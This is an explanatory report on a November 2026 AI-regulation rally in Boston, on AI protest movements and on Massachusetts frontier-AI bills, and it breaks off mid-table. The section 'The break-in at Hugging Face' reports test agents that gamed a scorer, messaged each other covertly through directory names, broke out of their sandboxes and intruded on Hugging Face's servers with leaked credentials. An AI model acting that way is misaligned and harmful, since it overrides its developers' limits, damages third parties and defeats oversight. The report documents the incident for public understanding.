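# The November 2026 rally for AI regulation at the Massachusetts State House

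## What happened on November 14 and the background to it

On Saturday, November 14, 2026, activists rallied for the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) in front of the Massachusetts State House in Boston. Little was recorded about the day. Two participants, Fantl and Riggs (2026), wrote about it nine days later in *Scoring AI safety rally chants*, a post on the web forum LessWrong. They describe the "AI regulation rally" as a positive experience overall, then discuss what they disliked about the chants. The phrase "AI regulation rally" links to the website of the March for an AI Treaty, which took place in several cities the same day. Participants in that march asked Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping for an agreement to stop the race to superintelligence, meaning AI that would outdo people at every kind of mental work. The Boston rally was therefore probably the local part of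 the march, though neither author says so. They do not give the turnout or name any speakers or organisers.

Regulation and a treaty are different demands, and different people would have to grant each.

### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. In July 2026, it included GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. A bank's fraud detector is not frontier AI, however well it works, because it is not general-purpose.

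Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas. A chess program that beats every human player does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. A system that outdid the best physicists, programmers and negotiators, each at their own work, would be a candidate. The word is also used more loosely. Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026) of the Associated Press report in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* that Trump calls AI in general "super intelligence". A ban on superintelligence sounds like a ban on AI to anyone who uses the word that way.

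Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems, which then do the same. For example, an agent (a model that works through long computer tasks by itself) might find a better training method. Its developer would use that method to train the next model, which would be better at research and find the next improvement sooner.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) again uses the standard example of failure, a boat-racing game. The programmers wanted an agent to win the race and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle through the same targets repeatedly and never finished the race. This behavior, which researchers call reward hacking, is harmless in a game.

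Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, need about 116 days to reach 10^26 operations. Many proposals limit training compute because an inspector can estimate it from the number of chips and their running time, without knowing what the finished model can do. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) outlines a treaty that includes a ban on large-scale training. Compute is a rough measure of danger, though, because a better training method produces a stronger model with the same number of operations.

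### Four demands

News reports on the 2026 protests often conflate four demands: rules for AI developers, a freeze on frontier AI, an international treaty, and limits on existing uses of AI.

Regulation, in the narrow sense, lets AI development continue but puts duties on the companies doing it. In September 2026, Sarah Heck, public policy chief at the AI company Anthropic, described one version, a national law that would require testing of frontier models and let the government block those that prove unsafe. Congress would have to pass such a law, but state legislatures can write rules too. In August, Massachusetts lawmakers were seeking the most stringent state-level safeguards in the country, according to Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*. Supporters of state action tend to regard it as second best. *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and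 guardrails can coexist* (Moberg, 2026) reported that Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator, said regulation should be a federal priority but that states should step in.

A freeze, or pause, would halt the development of stronger models and need not affect those already in use. Students in the Boston area planned a walkout for October 20 to call for a national freeze and more public oversight, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026). A Massachusetts law could hardly stop a company from training a model in another state. In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a law to force a pause. Other campaigners have appealed to the companies directly. In March 2026 dozens of protesters walked from Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco to the offices of OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. *SF protesters call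 for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reports that they asked the chief executives to commit publicly to a pause on the condition that everyone else agreed to one too. Companies can make this promise without legislation, but it would not bind any of them until every competitor had agreed.

The treaty would make the freeze international and leave the decision to heads of government. The organisers of a march in Washington ask for an international treaty banning the development of superintelligence (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, *March to Stop Superintelligence*). Another group marched from the Capitol to the State Department to demand that American diplomats open negotiations, according to the invitation to PauseAI DC's *DC March for an AI Treaty*. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, addressed the request to Trump and Xi by name,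 as the November marchers later did. Such a treaty could still let people use today's chatbots. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances while keeping access to current, safe applications. The treaty would need the support of both presidents, but they disagreed at a summit of Pacific Rim leaders in Shenzhen five days after the Boston rally. Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

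Limits on present uses of AI concern classrooms, public offices and the data centres that supply the computing power, and have little to do with superintelligence. The people who can grant them are mostly in local and state government: school committees, town boards, the governor and the state legislature. A series of workshops at MIT on shaping AI policy included a campaign against the state's use of ChatGPT, which Governor Maura Healey had introduced across the executive branch in February 2026. Someone could want ChatGPT out of schools and have no opinion on frontier research, or the reverse. Supporters of both causes gathered on the State House steps on October 20. Dozens of people called for a freeze on frontier AI, and the president of the state's largest teachers' union told the crowd that "our schools are not feeding troughs for AI investors", as the Daily Hampshire Gazette reported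 in *Ralliers demand frontier AI freeze at Beacon Hill rally* (2026).

Some well-known appeals leave open who should act. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 50,000 people had signed when AI Safety Newsletter reprinted it. The sentence they signed mentions no parliament, treaty or company, so supporters of either a national ban or a treaty could sign it.

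### The break-in at Hugging Face

Campaigners had been making most of these demands for some time. Three events between July and September 2026 brought the demands into the general news, beginning with a security test at OpenAI that got out of hand.

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known weakness. The agent has to break in and bring back a "flag", a string of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, virtual computers that were supposed to cut them off from the internet and from one another. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI, there were 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents later discussed among themselves came from those 198.

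The agents could reach one shared machine, a server that supplied software packages. On July 8, agents that were stuck began leaving messages for each other there by writing text into directory names. They also found a way to make the server pass their requests on to the internet. On July 10, one of them came across login credentials that other people had left exposed on the web. The credentials were for Hugging Face, a company that runs a large online repository of AI models and data. A day later, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and they obtained limited private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing its source. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and the company disclosed its own part on July 21.

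OpenAI let outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine the agents' messages and reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents used the message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed the scoring program would also check how they had got the flags, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have passed by simply submitting their flags.

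These figures are estimates. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The two accounts also differ in emphasis. OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a primary driver, while METR found that the agents focused more on the scorer than on answer keys. In both accounts the agents were aiming for a passing score, much as the boat was aiming for its targets, but this time the shortcut involved another company's computers.

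OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and conceded that capable agents could now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause its training. The episode gave campaigners a developer's own incident report to cite, whereas before July they had to rely on thought experiments about AI slipping out of its developers' control. However, the damage was small and the agents were working under reduced safeguards, so the episode is weaker evidence about the products that the public uses.

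### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, who worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list that a programmer saved that evening, has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. A day later, according to Fortune (2026), there were more than 1,200 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

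The signatories' stated worry was recursive self-improvement. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, reproduces their letter. They argue, roughly, that automated research may speed up AI progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that society may then need to buy time. But they say each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

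The third step of that argument has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma: everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the others do. This explains why people who run AI companies would ask a government to help restrain them. Their request was modest. The Decoder pointed out that the letter's signatories asked only for the ability to brake if necessary, not for a stop or a pause. They made none of the four demands, though they wanted the mechanisms that a freeze or a treaty would require.

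Legislators soon took up the word "pace." In early September, the lead lawmakers behind what they call the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety issued a statement, published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They wrote that coordinated efforts to pace development are likely the only mechanism that can prevent a catastrophe, and they called on the companies to work together on pacing, which the lawmakers' own laws could not compel.

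### Amodei's call for a slowdown

A few days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On Saturday, September 12, while his resignation was still in the news, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly by helping to build its successors, and because the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a fanatical collective. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

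Amodei also explained why he had seen little value in a pause in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive or plan well enough for anyone to learn much from studying them, so developers would have had no good use for the extra time. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he argued that another year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic promised to do without waiting for the others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevented this. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that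 he ranked those agreements by difficulty: a ban on narrow uses such as making biological weapons would be the easiest, joint testing before release harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. "Pacing does not mean halting model training", he wrote. The marchers wanted a treaty to stop the race, while the most ambitious agreement on his list would only slow it.

The heads of rival companies backed him within hours. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared, and that Altman agreed at half past twelve that "we need to pace the frontier". In the evening Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. None of them had to give anything up to express support, though Altman went furthest and promised to admit outside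 evaluators to OpenAI too.

Critics suspected a commercial motive. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who read the essay as a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their call was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that a company helps write to keep competitors out. That is a fair test, and Anthropic's promise on evaluators met only a small part of it, because giving outsiders access does not by itself slow development.

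Sacks also objected that a slowdown would let China catch up. Amodei had already conceded much of this, arguing that democratic countries can safely slow down only by as much as their companies lead, and that slowing further would require an agreement with Beijing. Anyone who accepts this reasoning and still wants a full stop has to ask for a treaty. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. The reaction in Massachusetts was friendlier. On September 14, NewBostonPost's *Maura Healey Calls For Federal AI Guardrails ‘Before It’s Too Late’* (2026) reported that Governor Maura Healey, who had brought ChatGPT into the state's offices seven months earlier, wanted federal regulation of AI.

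## How street protest against AI development grew, 2023 to September 2026

People had been holding street protests against AI development for almost three years when Amodei called for a slowdown. Most of the protests were tiny, and the largest drew a few hundred people. The protesters appealed at different times to diplomats, company heads and a city government.

### The first groups

PauseAI is the oldest of the groups still marching. Joep Meindertsma started it in the Netherlands in 2023 to call for a pause in frontier AI development. That October it called protests in several countries ahead of the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted on November 1 and 2. The protesters wanted their own countries' delegates to argue for a pause there. They reasoned that competition was too fierce for any nation to stop alone, an argument treaty campaigners still make. How many people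 turned out is unclear.

PauseAI set up a Dutch foundation in February 2024, according to its *Legal Information*, and now has branches in more than a dozen countries. The American branch, PauseAI US, is a separate legal entity, as Holly Elmore, who runs it, stresses in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*. PauseAI US explained that it lobbies politicians and so must follow American lobbying law closely. The two organisations later fell out, and PauseAI formally withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US. In *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, a discussion on LessWrong, participants argued over Elmore's habit of publicly condemning individuals who work on AI. One defended it, arguing that someone who goes far beyond normal expression makes it easier for others to speak out.

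An early march in Washington for an AI treaty drew very few people. The treaty was to ban superhuman AI until developers could build it safely. Anthony Fleming of PauseAI DC hosted the permitted march to the State Department and planned speeches at the end. The group's event page lists seven attendees, but that figure counts online registrations, so the actual turnout may have differed slightly.

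Stop AI, a group in San Francisco, chose confrontation instead. It modelled itself on climate groups such as Just Stop Oil, according to Techdirt, and in October 2024 it published a defence of barricading OpenAI's offices. A press release by Stop AI (2025) names Sam Kirchner, Guido Reichstadter and Derek Allen as co-founders and announces a protest outside OpenAI that July under the slogan "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!" KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* reported that Reichstadter later went to jail for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from the building. By then, a member of the group's defence team had served Altman with a subpoena on a theatre stage. Because its members were willing to face arrest, the small group could make national news, which a permitted protest of seven people could not.

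### London, February 2026

The first sizeable march took place in London on February 28, 2026. PauseAI's British branch organised it with a new group, Pull the Plug, and several smaller groups. The marchers walked from OpenAI through the streets around King's Cross station and stopped outside Google and Meta. They demanded that the heads of the leading AI companies publicly support a pause. The organisers saw such statements as a first step towards binding international regulation.

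PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 marchers and called the march the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI. The newsletter Transformer, which had a reporter there, estimated 300 at the peak (*‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*). Pull the Plug gave a total of 500 for the day, including a discussion meeting after the march. By any of these figures, the event was several times larger than PauseAI's London protest the previous summer, which drew a few dozen people.

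The main change since then was a new partner, Pull the Plug. Harry Atkinson, who had worked as a film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, had set it up at the end of 2025 as a popular movement. It campaigns against harms from existing AI products and wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. These are panels of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence and then deliberate. Transformer noted that earlier movements on climate and economics also asked for such assemblies, but rarely had much success.

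### San Francisco, March to September 2026

Three days after the London march, about a hundred people protested outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, according to a photographer's count in *SF OpenAI Pentagon Protest 01* (Hunter, 2026). They objected to the company's new deal with the Pentagon. Anthropic had just parted ways with the Pentagon over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The protesters chanted about robot wars and a surveillance state, and Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* called the politics of the backlash "still half-formed". Someone could join this protest without objecting to Anthropic or to the development of stronger models.

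On March 21 a different crowd began a march outside Anthropic's headquarters. Michaël Trazzi had organised it under the name Stop the AI Race. The group's one demand is that a company agree to pause if every other major company does too. It first made this demand of Google DeepMind at a protest in September 2025. According to the group, Hassabis said the following January that he would be open to the idea, and Amodei said he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race. The group wanted firm commitments instead, especially because Anthropic had dropped an earlier promise to pause if its AI became too dangerous.

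Campbell reported for local television that dozens of people protested that day. One of the speakers put the number at about 150 in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, but acknowledged that protests against data centres had probably been larger. According to the speaker, most of the marchers thought AI was quite likely to kill everyone, and virtually all of them knew somebody else who was going. The organisers had handed out flyers, but these brought in hardly anyone, which left the movement recruiting among friends of friends and limited how far it could grow.

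Trazzi assembled a coalition of 13 groups for the next march, on Saturday, July 11. Four days beforehand, the organisers expected about 200 people to walk from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hunter (2026) put the turnout at "hundreds" in *Photos*, a report for the local news site Mission Local. The novelist Robin Sloan, who took part, described a crowd in the low hundreds, a marching band and a "rabble-rousing robot" in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026). Sloan came because the march had a clear objective that the companies could conceivably meet, and would not have joined a march against AI in general.

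The break-in at Hugging Face was under way on the day of the largest San Francisco march, but the public did not yet know about it, so it did not add to the turnout.

The next protest was the smallest, and it came after the break-in, the employees' letter and Amodei's essay had all been in the news. Trazzi's group called it at a few days' notice for the morning of Thursday, September 17, the last day of Dreamforce, a large technology conference. Barmann (2026) announced it two days ahead in *Tuesday Morning Topline* and noted that OpenAI had just postponed its stock market flotation. Amodei and Altman had asked for government help and the federal government had not responded, so this time the marchers wanted San Francisco's mayor and board of supervisors to declare an AI emergency and halt frontier development within the city.

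*'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports that about two dozen people gathered. The New York Post reported "a few dozen", next to a conference that had drawn more than 40,000 that week. The weekday morning and short notice probably explain much of the drop from July. The size of these crowds is therefore a poor guide to public concern about AI, because it depended at least as much on the day of the week, the time to prepare and the number of partner organisations.

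### The march that waits for 100,000 people

Because of small turnouts at earlier protests, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, decided to set a date for its "Don't Build It" march in Washington only after 100,000 people had pledged to join. The march would call for a treaty banning superintelligence. People can pledge on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. MIRI intends to give at least a month's notice of the march. If too few people pledge, it will put its effort into other strategies.

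If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies explains the condition by saying that large marches can be very powerful but small ones "can send the wrong message". A hundred thousand people in the capital would show politicians that fear of extinction is not a fringe concern and that they would not be alone in speaking up about it. The condition also protects people who sign from travelling to Washington for a tiny march. By May 2026 the site had 1,056 pledges, about one per cent of the target, and another 1,896 people had asked for news of the march.

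Sympathisers raised two objections on LessWrong. Some thought a march of 10,000, or several local ones, would be the natural way to build up to 100,000. The page's designer replied that even 10,000 would require recruiting far outside the AI safety community, so organisers might as well aim for the full number. Others wanted a ban but could not sign a text containing the unqualified claim that everyone will die. The designer largely agreed with them and expected that a march of that size would need a broader message. Soares spoke at Trazzi's march in March without waiting for 100,000 people.

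### Fear of extinction and present harms

The London march and the July march grew by bringing together people who fear that AI will destroy humanity and people who object to what it is already doing. In London, PauseAI's leaders talked about extinction. Rachael Kent, a lecturer who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, hardly mentioned AI and attacked the power of large companies. Many marchers brought up data centres and their use of water. A picture-book illustrator carried a flag reading "AI is the thief of everything". PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd that they did not agree on everything but had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down".

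Working with other groups gives campaigners focused on extinction risk more supporters and helps them reach people outside their own circle. One supporter estimated that about half the participants in the July march came from groups of the kind that oppose data centres. PauseAI had listed artists, worried parents, climate activists and trade unions as possible allies in its plans. PauseAI US described working with representatives of SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, to "add an x-risk dimension" (existential risk, or the risk of extinction) to concerns that were mostly about the use of actors' digital likenesses. Actors worried about voice cloning might reasonably question whether this arrangement helps them or mainly helps PauseAI US.

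Opponents of AI's present harms gain attention and help by joining wider campaigns. Renee Spaziani, a resident of Union County, New Jersey, was fighting data centre construction there through council meetings and small demonstrations. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* describes how her group joined a "National Day of Protest" staged by Humans First, an anti-AI campaign aimed at conservatives. Some prospective protesters had emailed Spaziani to say they were uneasy about Humans First's politics. She had doubts too, but decided that "we need more eyes on Kenilworth", the borough where the protest took place, and insisted that her own focus was the data centre.

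The allies' demands are less compatible than their slogans. A freeze on new models would leave the current ones running, so it would not help illustrators whose work has already been used to train them. Sloan supports a pause but does not want to ban language models, and relays the argument that businesses could spend decades absorbing the existing ones. Andy, a musician on the London march, suggested licences for legitimate uses of AI, which would restrict products but still let companies train ever stronger models. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies with binding powers, but these might vote against a pause. Blocking a data centre comes closest to serving both camps, because companies need the computing power for training. But if the developer builds it in the next county instead, that satisfies the neighbours without stopping the race to develop AI.

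None of this has to break up the alliance while its members' demands remain unmet. Lurken told Transformer that both sides had good points and that there was no need to choose between them. The choice would become harder if a government offered one camp what it wanted, such as strict rules on copyright and children's safety but no limit on frontier research.

### "Manufactured panic"

Critics of the movement say that fear of AI is artificial. In November 2025 David Sacks, then an adviser to Trump, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". By this he meant a billion-dollar network of donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time. Fortune (2025) reports that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups calling for strict regulation or moratoriums. Weiss-Blatt traces much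 of their money to a few people, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

Political committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to Trump accused the safety movement of promoting rules in order to favour Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that two of the movement's most influential donors, Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in the company.

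In September 2026 critics extended the charge of orchestration to the marches. Thorne (2026), in *The Birth of a Panic*, presented the month's alarm about AI as an orchestrated launch. Ten days later Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, applied the idea to the Dreamforce protest, and Welborn (2026) shared the article with readers of the conservative site HotAir. Eastman argued that the protesters' "carefully curated message" and custom T-shirts suggested "something other than a grassroots movement". This evidence is weak, because T-shirts show that somebody organised the march, which Trazzi had never hidden, and a paid operation would presumably have produced more than a few dozen people.

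Humans First grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, and its early funding came from Moskovitz's foundation, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. The Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2025 statement against superintelligence, recommended a $200,000 grant to PauseAI US, according to its page *PauseAI US* (2026). That is a large grant for an organisation whose 2024 revenue was $288,319, a figure that Longterm Wiki's *Source Check* (2026) took from a tax filing. *Source Check* also puts donations to the Dutch foundation at €715,000 up to December 2025.

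Those sums are far below a billion dollars, and they did not make every branch financially secure. In spring 2026 the British organisers of the largest march had no funding beyond the end of June, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of *One year of PauseAI UK*. Before Sacks spoke of an industrial complex, Elmore had written that many of the usual charitable funders exclude political organisations and that the American group therefore depended on smaller donations. Techdirt, which is critical of the movement, treats Stop AI as outside the rich donors' network. It is not publicly clear who funds Stop the AI Race, and Sloan, who enjoyed the July march, wondered who had paid for the band.

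The organisers do not appear to have answered Eastman directly, but they generally say that the groups are grassroots and the worry is real. Accounts from inside the marches mostly support this. People came to the March protest because their friends were going. The marchers Transformer's reporter asked in London had not followed that week's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, so it seems unlikely that they were acting for Anthropic. Sacks's claim, however, was about public opinion at large, and we cannot tell from the sincerity of a few hundred marchers whether donors' money has shaped it.

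Campaigners against the industry have made the same kind of accusation in return. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* accuses Leading the Future, a political committee that it describes as funded by OpenAI and Palantir, of trying to discredit AI's critics by paying for fake accounts that called for violence. The Tech Oversight Project is an advocacy group and was relaying other reporters' work.

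*How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes a milder criticism that is harder for the marchers to dismiss. It expresses respect for anyone who sincerely fears extinction, but objects to organisations that survey the public to find which message turns people against AI and then spread it. That would include a group that worries about extinction but campaigns on water use or actors' voices because those issues are more popular. The London organisers have a fair defence, since they put both concerns on the same stage and told the crowd that they disagreed.

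## Massachusetts and AI law up to autumn 2026

The Massachusetts State House contains the governor's office and the state legislature, officially called the General Court. The governor and legislators can create crimes, place duties on companies that do business in the state, fund research and choose the software that civil servants use. They cannot sign treaties, because the US Constitution reserves that power to the federal government, and they cannot stop Congress from overriding state law, which is known as preemption. Regulation was therefore the demand that legislators were best placed to meet, out of those that activists brought to the building in autumn 2026. By the November rally, the Senate had passed strict rules for frontier AI developers, but the House had not.

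### Laws in force

Massachusetts had no law written for frontier AI developers in November 2026, but some of its older laws applied to AI. In April 2024 Attorney General Andrea Campbell published an advisory explaining how. *Massachusetts Attorney General Shares Artificial Intelligence Guidance* (2024), a summary by the law firm Orrick, describes it as the first AI guidance that any state attorney general had given to businesses. For AI, attorneys general rely on consumer protection law, which forbids loosely defined "unfair or deceptive acts or practices." A company that lied to customers about what its chatbot could do might be sued under existing law. But consumer law does not require developers to disclose how dangerous an unreleased model is.

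The state has also acted against deepfakes, which are AI-made images, video or audio that pass for real. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to share AI-generated "revenge porn". Massachusetts had enacted a similar law almost a year earlier, according to Senator Mike Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026).

Legislators have found it harder to regulate deepfakes in elections. In 2024 the Senate adopted an amendment by Moore to the economic development bill, offering "temporary protections" against them, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's list of changes to the bill. In June 2026 legislators were still considering a bill on AI and election disinformation.

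### Pending bills

Most of the other AI bills before the legislature concerned ways AI was already being used. In October 2025 a Senate committee voted unanimously to advance five of them, according to Senator Mike Moore's *Massachusetts Senate Committee Advances Five AI Regulation Bills* (2025). Some gave general responsibilities to AI developers and users, and others dealt with particular abuses such as election misinformation. By June 2026, legislators were also considering rules for insurers that use AI to decide on health coverage and employers that use it to judge their staff. S.2619, which the Senate passed in September 2025, is a general data privacy bill that would limit the personal data companies may collect. In August 2026 Representative Erika Uyterhoeven filed *An Act establishing the Massachusetts Digital Commonwealth* (2026), a 58-page bill that opens with AI's influence on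 decisions about housing, jobs, health care and education.

Senator Barry Finegold had been working on frontier AI legislation since January 2025, when he filed *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025). The AI rules that the Senate passed in July 2026 were part of a much larger economic development bill. That bill would authorise $575.4 million of borrowing, including $75 million to develop and apply AI, the Daily Hampshire Gazette reported. It would also allow two-family houses on residential lots across the state, cap the resale price of concert tickets and let towns bring back happy hour.

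The same bill contains two more AI measures, according to a Senate press release reproduced in Will Brownsberger's *Economic Development Bill* (2026). One makes it a crime to create, possess or share AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, with up to ten years in prison for sharing them. The other bans armed robots, with exceptions for the military, defence companies and bomb disposal.

### The Senate's rules for frontier developers

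The Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3178* contains the basic rules, which apply to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A smaller company that trained such a model would still have to publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents.

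The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The definition would not cover a school chatbot that gave a child dangerous advice.

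Large developers would have to write, publish and follow a safety framework. These frameworks usually describe how a company assesses and addresses risks and how it protects its models from theft. Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that leading companies already publish some of this voluntarily. The bill would let the attorney general sue a large developer that broke its own framework, made a false statement about it or failed to publish a required document. The maximum penalty would be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

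Developers would also have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the attorney general. If there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in within days, which would have easily met the 15-day deadline, but the law might not have required a report. Because the break-in injured nobody, it would probably count as a critical safety incident only if the loss of control demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", and a company and a regulator could disagree about that in good faith.

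The 10^26 threshold could also miss some capable models, because compute is only a rough measure of danger. The attorney general would have to review the definitions every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature could make them.

### Amendment 471

On July 23 Senator Rush offered an amendment to the economic development bill, No. 471, that would make these rules considerably stricter. The text is in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026). The Senate adopted the amendment and passed the bill shortly after midnight.

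The amendment would require large developers to publish a risk report at least every 180 days. The report would cover the models they offer to the public and any materially more capable models they use internally. It would have to contain enough evidence and reasoning for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk.

Once a year, outside auditors would check whether the company was complying with the bill's transparency rules, including its own safety framework. At least every 120 days, independent evaluators would assess the catastrophic risks of its models. A company that fully followed a weak safety framework could satisfy the auditors, but the evaluators could still conclude that its models were dangerous.

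The evaluators would have access to the company's most capable models and to unredacted versions of its published documents, and the company would have to answer their questions reasonably. They would assess how well the models could automate AI research, which recursive self-improvement depends on. They would also state whether they disagreed with the company's risk report and whether the company had redacted too much. They would publish their own report within 30 days of giving it to the company, with redactions only for matters such as trade secrets and security. In his September plan, published seven weeks later, Amodei asked companies to admit outside evaluators voluntarily. The amendment would make regular outside evaluation compulsory, though it would not put evaluators permanently inside the company.

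Developers could pay their evaluators at market rates unless the attorney general arranged other funding. Payment could not depend on the result, and evaluators would have to disclose their finances and be independent of the company. An evaluator who hoped for repeat business would still have a reason to be lenient. To reduce that pressure, the amendment asks the attorney general to look for pooled or public funding and allows the office to publish ratings of the evaluators.

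Ryan noted in August that the state could not use the findings to halt AI development. A company could publish an alarming evaluation and release the model the next day, as long as it kept to its own framework. Anthropic supports the bill but wants more than this. Brian Peters, its head of government affairs for North America, said in Boston in September that independent evaluators should check companies' claims and that the government "needs to have the power to step in". Moberg reported the remark from an event Anthropic had sponsored.

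### California, New York and Illinois

Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". A comparison with other states largely supports this claim, though Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus that frontier developers should implement and publish safety frameworks. The states differ mainly in who checks that the frameworks work. The table draws on two further summaries, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

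| State | Takes effect | Main duties | Required outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish a framework; report incidents within 15 days | None |
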